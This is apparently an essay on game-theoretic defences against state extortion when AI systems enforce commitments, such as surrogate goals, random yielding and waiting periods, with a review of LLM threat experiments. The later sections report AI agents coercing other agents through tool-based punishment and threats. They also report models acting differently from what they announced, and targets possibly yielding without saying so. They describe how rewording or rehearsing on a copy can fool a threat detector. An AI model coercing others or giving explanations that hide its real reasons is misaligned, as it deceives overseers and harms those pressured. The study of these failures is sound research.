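AI speeds up making a commitment more than proving it. A government might take months to pass a law that binds it, and its rivals would read about the debate in the newspapers. It could activate a prepared AI system in seconds, but proving to a rival that the system is real would still require inspections, intelligence reports or long negotiations. The faster a state can bind itself relative to the time its rival needs to confirm it, the more likely both are to commit before either can confirm the other's commitment, as in the fourth case in the table.

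Programs that can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, could prevent collisions between commitments, but only if one of them can still respond to what it reads. Each state would prefer the other's program to be the flexible one. Kokotajlo also points out that agents whose reasoning is visible to others cannot bluff and are under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.

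Automation also takes away chances to back down. Human commitments often fail because a minister loses her nerve, a general asks for confirmation or a government extends its own deadline. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, these failures keep collisions rare. If each side's commitment holds 50% of the time, a quarter of their confrontations end in a collision. If automation raises that to 95%, about 90% do. The real figures would differ, partly because B has much more to lose than the negotiators in the model. But a state that makes its own commitment more reliable also makes a collision more likely whenever its rival has done the same. Safeguards such as a delay before execution could restore some chances to back down, provided the states build them in before binding themselves.

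## Refusal policies that limit the damage

If State B always refuses, it loses 40 whenever it meets a threat that State A cannot call off. B could reduce that loss by sometimes yielding at random, by giving its AI system a harmless target for threats, by agreeing with A that commitments bind only after a delay, or by making its grid less vulnerable. Only some of these changes also keep threats unprofitable.

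### Yielding at random

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers will offer very little to a responder known to accept anything. She can prevent this by rejecting every offer below $5, but then both get nothing when a proposer offers $4 because he believes it is fair.

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races also works here. It is to accept unfair terms just rarely enough that the other side doesn't profit from proposing them. If a proposer splitting $10 offers $1 and keeps $9, the responder accepts slightly less than five times in nine. The proposer never gains by offering less than half, and the responder still collects something from most low offers.

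The same method works against a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel in the game of Chicken. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which seems fair. A driver facing someone who cannot swerve should therefore swerve about 97% of the time, so that the committed driver averages about 1.85, less than the coin toss would have given him. The other driver loses about 4 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by never swerving.

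State B has less room to yield, because A is entitled to nothing and B must keep A's average gain from a threat below 0. For a demand worth 10, B can yield just under 23% of the time before A starts to gain from threats on average. Responsive threateners still leave B alone, and B's average loss to an unresponsive one falls from 40 to about 33. B would do better to always yield if more than 30% of threateners were unresponsive, which is only slightly above the 25% limit for a policy of never yielding.

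The improvement is small because A loses so little by attacking. In Chicken, the committed driver risks losing 100 to gain 5, so even a slight risk of a crash deters him. If A lost 30 by disabling the grid, B could yield just under 75% of the time and would lose about 17.5 on average, and it could tolerate up to 57% of threateners being unresponsive. Random yielding therefore helps least against attacks that do little harm to the attacker, which AI may make more common.

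B also has to know how much A loses by attacking. The table shows what happens when B bases its chance of yielding on a correct or an incorrect estimate of that loss.

| A's true cost of attacking | B's estimate | B's chance of yielding | A's average payoff from a threat | B's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Just under 23% | Just under 0 | 33 |
| 30 | 30 | Just under 75% | Just under 0 | 17.5 |
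| 3 | 30 | Just under 75% | 6.75 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 3 | Just under 23% | −21 | 33 |

It is dangerous for B to overestimate how much A would lose by carrying out the attack. A then gains 6.75 per threat, so it makes one every time, and B loses 17.5 each time, compared with 10 if it always yielded. If B underestimates A's loss, A still doesn't gain by making threats, and B only refuses more often than it needs to when an unresponsive threatener appears. B should therefore choose a figure near the bottom of its range of estimates, and refuse every time if it has no idea how much A would lose. It should also refuse every time if A might gain from carrying out the threat, for example by frightening other states, because then no chance of yielding would be low enough to deter A.

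B must also yield less often as the demand rises. If B yielded 23% of the time whatever A wanted, A could demand something worth 39 and expect to gain almost 7. B's system would have to estimate what each demand is worth to A and set the odds to match, yielding just under 9% of the time to a demand worth 30.

A lottery also creates problems of trust. B's ministers would be tempted to draw again if the first result was a refusal, and A would be tempted to repeat its threat in the hope of a better draw. If each draw had a 23% chance of concession, three draws per dispute would lead B to yield at least once in more than half of all disputes. B therefore has to draw only once per dispute and treat a renewed or slightly altered threat as part of the same dispute. A machine might do this more reliably than a cabinet, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether B had followed the odds, since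 a single concession, which would prove a breach of an unconditional policy, is allowed under a random one.

### Giving the threatener a harmless target

B could instead accept that threats will sometimes lead to a refusal and make sure the refusal does no damage. One way to do this is with a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others can aim their threats at something harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, lists the main work on the idea in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The group credits the proposal to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

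In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives. Few people could change what they care about in this way, but designers might be able to give an AI system such a goal.

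*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of driving Bob out of the market. If his agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 but his business is unharmed.

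B could likewise instruct its AI system to treat the destruction of one of A's own satellites as if it were the loss of B's power grid. Suppose the satellite is worth 3 to A, which is also what A would lose by attacking the grid, and B's system yields to 70% of threats. A averages 6.1 per threat whether it threatens the grid or the satellite. B's average loss falls from 19 to 7 if A threatens the satellite, because B then loses nothing when its system refuses.

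The two threats have to be equally useful to A. If A lost 6 by destroying the satellite, or if B's system was less likely to yield to save it, A would threaten the grid. If A lost only 1 by destroying the satellite, threatening it would be worthwhile even if B's chance of yielding was as low as 9%, so B would face more threats. Baumann calls a surrogate goal that avoids both problems "threatener-neutral". If the threats are exactly equally useful, A has no reason to prefer the satellite, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could also become slightly less likely to yield to the original threat. This could backfire if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal and attacked what the principal really cared about.

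A surrogate goal also preserves A's bargaining power. An unconditional refusal would reduce A's expected gain from 6.1 to zero, giving A a reason to obstruct B's commitment or punish B for making it. Baumann points out that any such punishment would harm what the target originally cared about. A loses nothing if B adopts a surrogate goal, so it has less reason to refuse to inspect the system. A surrogate goal protects B if A carries out a threat, but it doesn't discourage threats, and B still gives up the disputed asset 70% of the time.

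B could combine a surrogate goal with an unconditional refusal. A threatener that misjudged B's resolve would then destroy its own satellite instead of attacking the grid. This would protect B from only some unresponsive threateners. One that never studied B's policy would not know about the satellite, and one that wanted to frighten other states would prefer to black out a city.

### Why a threatener might still choose the grid

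B may not know all of A's costs. Suppose A has already broken into the grid and could disable it at a cost of only 1. A satellite worth 3 is then a poor substitute. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem by assuming that only the threatener knows how costly each threat is to carry out. B could choose a target that costs A less, but that would make threats more attractive. The less B knows about A's costs, the more it has to concede to be confident that A will prefer the harmless target.

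A second difficulty is proving that the system cares about the satellite. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that people usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour. But a well-designed surrogate goal should not affect behaviour outside threats, since B does not want its system to spend money protecting A's satellites. B could let the system waste some money this way as evidence, or let A inspect the system directly, which brings back the problem of interpreting a trained model's weights.

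Delegation is essential because the loss of a foreign satellite would not frighten B's ministers. If they could override the system, they would refuse every threat against the satellite but might still yield to save the grid, so A would threaten the grid. B therefore has to remove the override. An unconditional refusal also requires this, but for the opposite reason. Here, A must believe that the system will sometimes hand over the asset when the government could safely refuse.

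A could also threaten the grid and the satellite together to maximize its threat. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres of any size, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can make a bigger sphere. Another problem arises if B's allies depend on its grid but have surrogate goals of their own. A might then prefer to threaten the grid because that would put pressure on all of them at once.

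### Agreements that replace the collision

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how they would otherwise have behaved. A and B would probably disagree about who would have backed down, so an agreement that does not depend on the answer would be valuable.

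In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off raising an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. The parliaments could instead forbid armies and tell the commissions to treat a clash between their demands as if it were a war.

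The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. Where the two countries would have fought a war, their leaders now only make conflicting claims to the desert. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country without an army could otherwise be invaded. The argument depends on the assumptions that the commissions treat games with the same structure alike and that they ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does.

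*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies a similar idea to programs that can read each other. Each side submits a program that behaves as it otherwise would, unless both programs have a renegotiation clause and their decisions would lead to a bad outcome for both. In that case, they switch to a better outcome. A and B could agree that if B refused to yield to A's threat, A's system would scrap the satellite instead of disabling the grid.

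Keeping A's loss at 3 preserves its reason not to make a threat. If both systems instead cancelled the confrontation and returned to 0, A would risk nothing by making a threat, and any chance that B might yield would make one worthwhile.

B's incentives could change too. Once a refusal is harmless, B has good reason to choose a system that yields less often than the 70% in the example. If A foresees this, it will reject the agreement and keep threatening the real grid. B could promise not to toughen its system, but if it picked a less compliant model from several candidates, A might never find out. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take greater risks. It expects the other side to join only if doing so does not encourage higher demands.

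The Center argues that an agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that it has something at stake in the threats when it decides how firmly to bargain. If B first committed to a hard line and then made refusal harmless, A could suspect that B had never intended to bear the risk.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how an outsider could make such agreements possible in more games. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9 points, and every other outcome gives the two players a total of 6. Instead of playing directly, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", they choose a harmless outcome but pay the outsider 24 points, which leaves each as badly off as in a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance.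 If he thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will write "dare", he should be willing to pay up to two thirds of a point for it, and the players share what he pays whatever happens.

In the worked example, instead of a collision, A would pay the outsider 3 and B would pay it 40. Apart from its share of the sale price, B would be no better off than after a blackout, but its hospitals would keep their electricity. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can transfer value without loss or limit and that the outsider cannot influence what they do. Between states, an outsider due to collect 43 from a confrontation would have a strong reason to provoke one.

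Even when safe improvements exist, the players also have to agree on which one to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each of several sizes and found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements substantially more common. But payments also tended to make agreement harder, because they let one player claim more of the gain at the other's expense. States that cannot agree on who should own an asset may also fail to agree on a harmless way to fight over it.

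### A waiting period before commitments bind

Both states might avoid a collision if they had time to discover that their commitments were incompatible. A proposed protocol called Boomerang would give them that time. The name refers to a game of Chicken in which the steering wheel a driver throws away comes back once, giving the driver a chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a registry that everyone trusts to record when each commitment was made. This could be a powerful international body or a blockchain, which is a shared digital ledger that no single participant controls. Suppose A registers its threat on 1 March and B, which has not yet seen it, registers its refusal on 2 March. With a 30-day waiting period, A's commitment would become binding on 31 March and B's on 1 April.

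During the wait before its commitment becomes binding, each state sends the registry a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The registry opens the decision after the binding date, so the state can't make its commitment credible early. To discourage leaks, the policy lets anyone who learns the decision before it is opened cancel the commitment.

Normally, only the state whose commitment binds later can make its decision depend on the other's. Here that state is B, so B can promise to withdraw its refusal if A keeps its threat. If A does keep it, B yields and loses 10 instead of 40. If B had registered first, A could have withdrawn its threat, and both would have ended at 0. An extra rule lets the first state make its decision depend on a later offer, so B could offer something that A values more than the asset and B values less.

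If each state is equally likely to register first, A averages 5 and B averages −5, compared with −3 and −40 in a collision. But each state gains 10 by registering first rather than second, so the protocol creates a race to register. Its designer accepts this race and tries to prevent later ones. For instance, the waiting period has a fixed length because states would otherwise hurry to end it. B could register a general refusal long before any dispute, although A could register a general threat just as early.

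A waiting period may also make extortion more attractive. If A can withdraw a threat whenever B turns out to have registered first, A can try extortion without risking the loss of 3. B could discourage this by keeping its refusal even when it registers second, but then the collision is possible again. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent may reject a conditional commitment because the other side could exploit it by making high demands.

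States could also avoid the registry. State A could secretly give its attack system an irrevocable order, or announce its decision through an intermediary with a record of honesty. The protocol works only if commitments made outside the registry are less convincing or more burdensome, and no authority can currently impose that on states. The protocol seems better suited to accidental conflicts, such as one where State A believes a treaty entitles it to the asset, because the delay would give both governments time to notice the misunderstanding.

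### Making the threatened harm smaller

B could reduce the damage without A's cooperation by installing backup generators, keeping spare transformers and dividing the grid so that one attack cannot disable all of it. Suppose these measures cut the harm from 40 to 15. Refusal is then the better policy as long as fewer than 67% of threateners are unresponsive, compared with 25% without the measures. If 10% are unresponsive and the policy deters all the others, B's average loss falls from 4 to 1.5 per potential threatener. The measures would be worth up to 2.5 per potential threatener to B for this reason alone.

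Lower exposure also makes B's refusal easier to believe. Once threatened, B would prefer to refuse if it thought the chance that A would carry out its threat was below two thirds, compared with one quarter when the harm was 40. Even if A was certain to carry it out, a penalty of just over 5 for yielding would be enough to bind B, down from just over 30. If the harm was below 10, B would refuse without any commitment or an AI system to enforce one, because losing the grid would be less damaging than losing the asset.

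A could respond by asking for less. If a blackout would do B harm worth 8, B would still prefer to hand over something worth 7. Backups limit how much A can extort with a particular threat, but they do not end extortion. A might also threaten something B has not protected, such as its ports or payment systems, or turn to a neighbour with a weaker grid. Protection can also deter threats if it makes the attack harder. If carrying out the attack left A worse off by 6 instead of 3, A would expect to gain from a threat for something worth 10 only if it put the chance of yielding above 37.5%.

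Unlike a surrogate goal, backups help against storms, equipment failures and attacks that come without a demand. They also limit the damage when B's own system makes a mistake, such as blocking payment for a needed repair.

Changing how the system values outcomes does not limit the damage if a threat is carried out. Baumann mentions a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to reduce the size of threats by capping how bad any outcome can be in an agent's calculations. If B's system counted every harm above 9 as 9, it would refuse to give up an asset worth 10. But B's population would still suffer the full blackout if A carried out the threat.

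### What each change requires

The four changes rely on different information and leave B with different losses when A's threat is binding. The figures assume that B would otherwise always refuse.

| Change | What B must know | What A must believe | B's loss if both sides are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random yielding | A's cost of attacking and the value of the demand to A | B will follow the odds and draw only once | 10 or 40, averaging about 33 |
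| Surrogate goal | A harmless act that costs A as much as the attack | B's system will respond to both threats in the same way | 0 if A uses the harmless target, otherwise 40 |
| Waiting period | Whether A has registered a threat, and when | The registry is reliable and binds both states | 0 or 10 if one side withdraws, otherwise 40 |
| Lower exposure | Which systems A could attack and how to protect them | Nothing, though A is less likely to make a threat if it knows about the backups | 15 |

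A surrogate goal protects B best in a collision, but it does nothing if A ignores it. Reducing exposure still leaves B with a loss of 15, but it is the only change that works whatever A believes. It also combines well with the other changes. For example, with the harm reduced to 15, random yielding would leave B with an average loss of about 14 to an unresponsive threatener, instead of 33.

B has to build random yielding and surrogate goals into its system before the government gives up control of it. If B locks in a simple refusal, it can still buy generators later, but it can no longer add either one.

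## How AI models behave when threatened

State B's system would have to recognise an extortionate threat, refuse it every time, and still accept fair offers and heed real warnings. Researchers have tested parts of this in simulated crises, written scenarios and exchanges between AI agents. The first two experiments below show how models tend to respond to threats. They are weaker evidence of how well a model would carry out B's rule, because neither tested whether a model given a policy of never yielding could be made to break it.

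### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

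The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, the smallest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Models that de-escalated became less violent but did not accommodate the opponent or withdraw.

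The models also made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to follow through, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model's unconvincing threats. The figure also does not measure how often opponents yielded, because an opponent that de-escalated might have done so anyway, and at least some of the threats were meant to deter, such as a promise to respond if the other state advanced further.

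Payne concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. The game ended on the seventh. But when GPT-5.2 played against itself, credibility was equally high on both sides, and the game lasted all 40 turns with neither side going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini's copies rated each other as much less credible and reached the nuclear stage on the first turn. Each model played itself only once, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

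Credibility seems to help only if the opponent expects resistance. In games without a deadline, opponents predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so they escalated against it. State B would likewise gain nothing from being known as predictable if State A predicted that it would yield.

### Why stubbornness in a game is not a commitment

The rules of the game favoured models that did not concede. The more aggressive side gained territory, and in one scenario the instructions warned that backing down would drive allies away. B's system would instead have an incentive to yield, because refusing could harm B far more than yielding. The games do not show whether a model would keep refusing when yielding was clearly the better choice, which is when B would need its commitment to hold.

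There were also few games, with each model taking one side 14 times. A model that conceded in 19% of games would still have about a 5% chance of never conceding in 14, if the games were independent. A 19% chance of yielding is enough to make a threat worthwhile if A demands something worth 30. To show with the same confidence that a model conceded in fewer than 1% of games, testers would need about 300 games without a concession.

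GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its games against the other models without deadlines and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but it won six of the eight games with deadlines and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing or restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne acknowledges that other details of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the difference.

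This matters for B because extortionists usually set deadlines. A model could refuse every threat in tests without a deadline but behave differently with an hour left. The deadline made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but a deadline might make a different model, or the same model in a different scenario, more likely to yield.

The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions either. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of cases. The models were allowed to deceive and broke no order by doing so, but the mismatches still suggest that B could not find out how its system would act by asking it.

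### Criticism of the simulations

Some of the violence came from the design of the simulation. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, an "accident" had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. An online essay, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe, never milder. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme in both cases, but elsewhere describes the model as willing to start an all-out nuclear war.

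The accidents affected only nuclear-level actions, so they cannot explain why no model made a concession. They could have distorted the responses to threats, since a model that meant to de-escalate might have escalated by accident. There were 46 accidents in about 650 decisions, so their effect on the 27% figure was probably modest.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert, make a different criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. This is a strong objection to using the results to predict human wars, but a weak one here, since B wants to know how a model behaves.

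Their explanation of the results is more troubling for B. They point out that the best-known writing on nuclear strategy is about threats, commitment and resolve, and that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to de-escalate or tolerate defeat. If the models were imitating these texts, their refusal to back down might not carry over to a dispute about money or stolen files, where they could draw on advice about compromise instead.

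AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) questions whether governments would put an AI system in this position. It argues that political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that nobody has training data from a nuclear war. Both points apply to B to some extent, because its leaders would be giving up a decision about the country's power supply, and there are few examples of one state extorting another by threatening its grid.

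### Ordinary threats and pointless ones

Oesterheld and colleagues studied how models make the simpler choice of whether to give in to a threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. If he refuses, it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model would yield.

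Each threat had three versions. In the first, the threatened act would harm the target, as the rumours would harm David. In the second, the threatener would do something that cost it just as much but did no harm, such as burning its own money. In the third, it would do something pointless, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues were unsure whether this was a reasonable strategy, though it might sound ideal for B. Never giving in would also have made their main experiment trivial, because a model that refuses every threat already treats them all alike. They changed the prompt to produce more varied responses, so the yielding rates in the main experiment depend partly on that prompt and are a poor guide to what the models would do without it.

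Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this comes from the models' training text. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves otherwise, the victim probably has a reason to dislike the bread. A model that has learned to continue such stories may assume that the threat works. The researchers added instructions not to give in to pointless threats.

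A system with this fault would be easy to exploit. If A threatened to do something that would lower its own payoff by only 0.1, making a demand worth 10 would benefit A on average once the chance of yielding passed 1%. A would not need access to B's power grid or anything else B valued.

The wording of a threat also affected the answers. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it, so they gave in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the phrase. People make such mistakes too, but a minister who misread a message could ask a colleague before giving in.

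### Three ways to change a model's response

In the main experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a model given a surrogate goal would yield to the harmless threat as often as it would have yielded to the real one. They tried three basic methods.

The simplest method used a prompt that explained the idea and gave examples of how to tell the different kinds of threat apart. The second was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, which means training it further, on sample answers that responded to harmless threats as if they were ordinary ones. The third divided the task into steps, each in a separate conversation. A model first decided whether a message contained a harmless threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version.

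The steps run in separate conversations because a model may be less likely to yield if its input shows that the threat is harmless. The conversation that produces the answer therefore never includes the original message or the explanation of surrogate goals.

To check for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could stop money from burning. A good method should not change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

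| Method | How closely responses to the two threats matched | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned step by step, over 10 if it did not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close behind fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

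Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model declined to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

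These results are more encouraging about the design of B's system than about its reliability. B could keep the detection step and replace the last step with ordinary software that refuses whenever the detector finds extortion. The refusal would then not depend on a model's reasoning or its response to a threatened blackout. But the system would depend entirely on the detector, which the experiments did not test against an opponent trying to fool it.

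The paper appeared in April 2026, but its experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Newer models may follow instructions better and be less likely to give in to pointless threats, but B would have to test that.

### Threats between newer AI agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, in exchanges where one AI agent pressures another to approve something. In the coercion part of the study, the attacking agent punished its target as a demonstration in 65% of exchanges, made a conditional threat in 54%, escalated in 44%, and made what the study calls a collateral threat in 40%. Depending on the model, attackers made conditional threats anywhere from never to almost always.

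Two Claude models' messages contained threats in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but the models used a tool to punish their targets in about a quarter of exchanges, almost always by recording the target's review as an obstacle to a release. A detector that read only messages would miss this kind of pressure. State A could apply similar pressure by blacking out one town for ten minutes and then politely asking about the disputed asset.

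The targets' explanations also did little to help identify coercion. In messages approving the attacker's request, the targets mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, but never gave them as a reason to approve. The threats may have made no difference, or the targets may have yielded without saying so. B's officials therefore could not rely on their system's explanations to tell whether it had given in.

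### Telling threats from offers and warnings

B's system could mistake a fair offer or a real warning for extortion, or miss a disguised threat, because A's message may not reveal A's motive.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives a rule for identifying threats in messages between AI systems that negotiate over road use. A message is a threat if the sender signals that it will make the other side worse off unless the other side changes its behaviour. An aggressive tone alone is not enough. Mentioning that the talks may fail, or that the bargaining mechanism imposes a consequence, counts only if the sender explicitly uses that outcome as leverage.

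This rule is sensible for its purpose, but B's system could still mistake ordinary trade for a threat or miss a real threat when using it. Suppose a gas supplier tells B that it will raise its price unless B signs a contract by Friday. Under the rule, the system would label this a threat. Now suppose A announces that an automated system will disable B's grid on Friday and that nobody can stop it. The next day, A separately proposes that B transfer the asset. A detector that looked at each message alone might classify the first as a description of a mechanism and the second as a diplomatic proposal.

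An opponent of a settlement could also deliberately trigger a mistaken refusal. If State C wanted to keep A and B from resolving their dispute, it could forge a threat in A's name. B's system might then reject a fair agreement that both governments wanted.

### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose B receives 1,000 proposals a year, 10 of them extortionate, and its system classifies 99% of each kind correctly. The system refuses almost all of the 10 extortionate proposals, but it also refuses about 10 of the 990 fair ones, so half of its refusals are mistakes. If each lost deal would have been worth 1 to B, B loses about as much from these mistakes each year as it would from one concession to A.

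If the policy works, a larger share of refusals will be mistakes. If it deters all but one of the extortionate demands, about ten in every eleven refusals will be mistaken. B's government would then see a system that mostly blocked useful agreements, and might regret making it irrevocable.

The other 1% error, accepting a disguised threat, does little damage if A has only one attempt. A's chance of success is far below the 23% it needs to profit from a demand worth 10, and still below the roughly 7% it needs for a demand worth 40. A policy that B means to be unconditional can therefore fail occasionally and still deter A, as random yielding can.

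But A may be able to reword its demand several times before the deadline. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 27 versions give A an overall chance of almost 24%, and the threat becomes profitable. If the demand is worth 30, ten versions are enough to make the threat profitable.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which could help A even more. A wording that fools a model once will probably fool it again. If A has rehearsed on a copy of B's system, or on a similar model, its chance of success could be close to 100%, even though the system makes mistakes on only 1% of typical messages. AI Frontiers gives this kind of manipulation as one reason not to trust AI with nuclear decisions, and notes that protecting systems against it has proved very difficult.

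B could make the system stricter about possible threats, but it would then refuse more fair proposals. If B cut the share of threats that get through from 1% to 0.5%, and this raised the share of fair proposals refused from 1% to 2%, A would need 53 versions of its demand instead of 27. That is little trouble for a state that can generate them automatically. B would lose about 20 fair deals a year instead of 10.

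Alternatively, once the system detected a threat over an asset, it could refuse every later proposal about that asset. This would stop A from trying again after a failed attempt, but not from rehearsing beforehand. It would also prevent B from accepting a fair settlement if a new government in A dropped the threat and offered to buy the asset.
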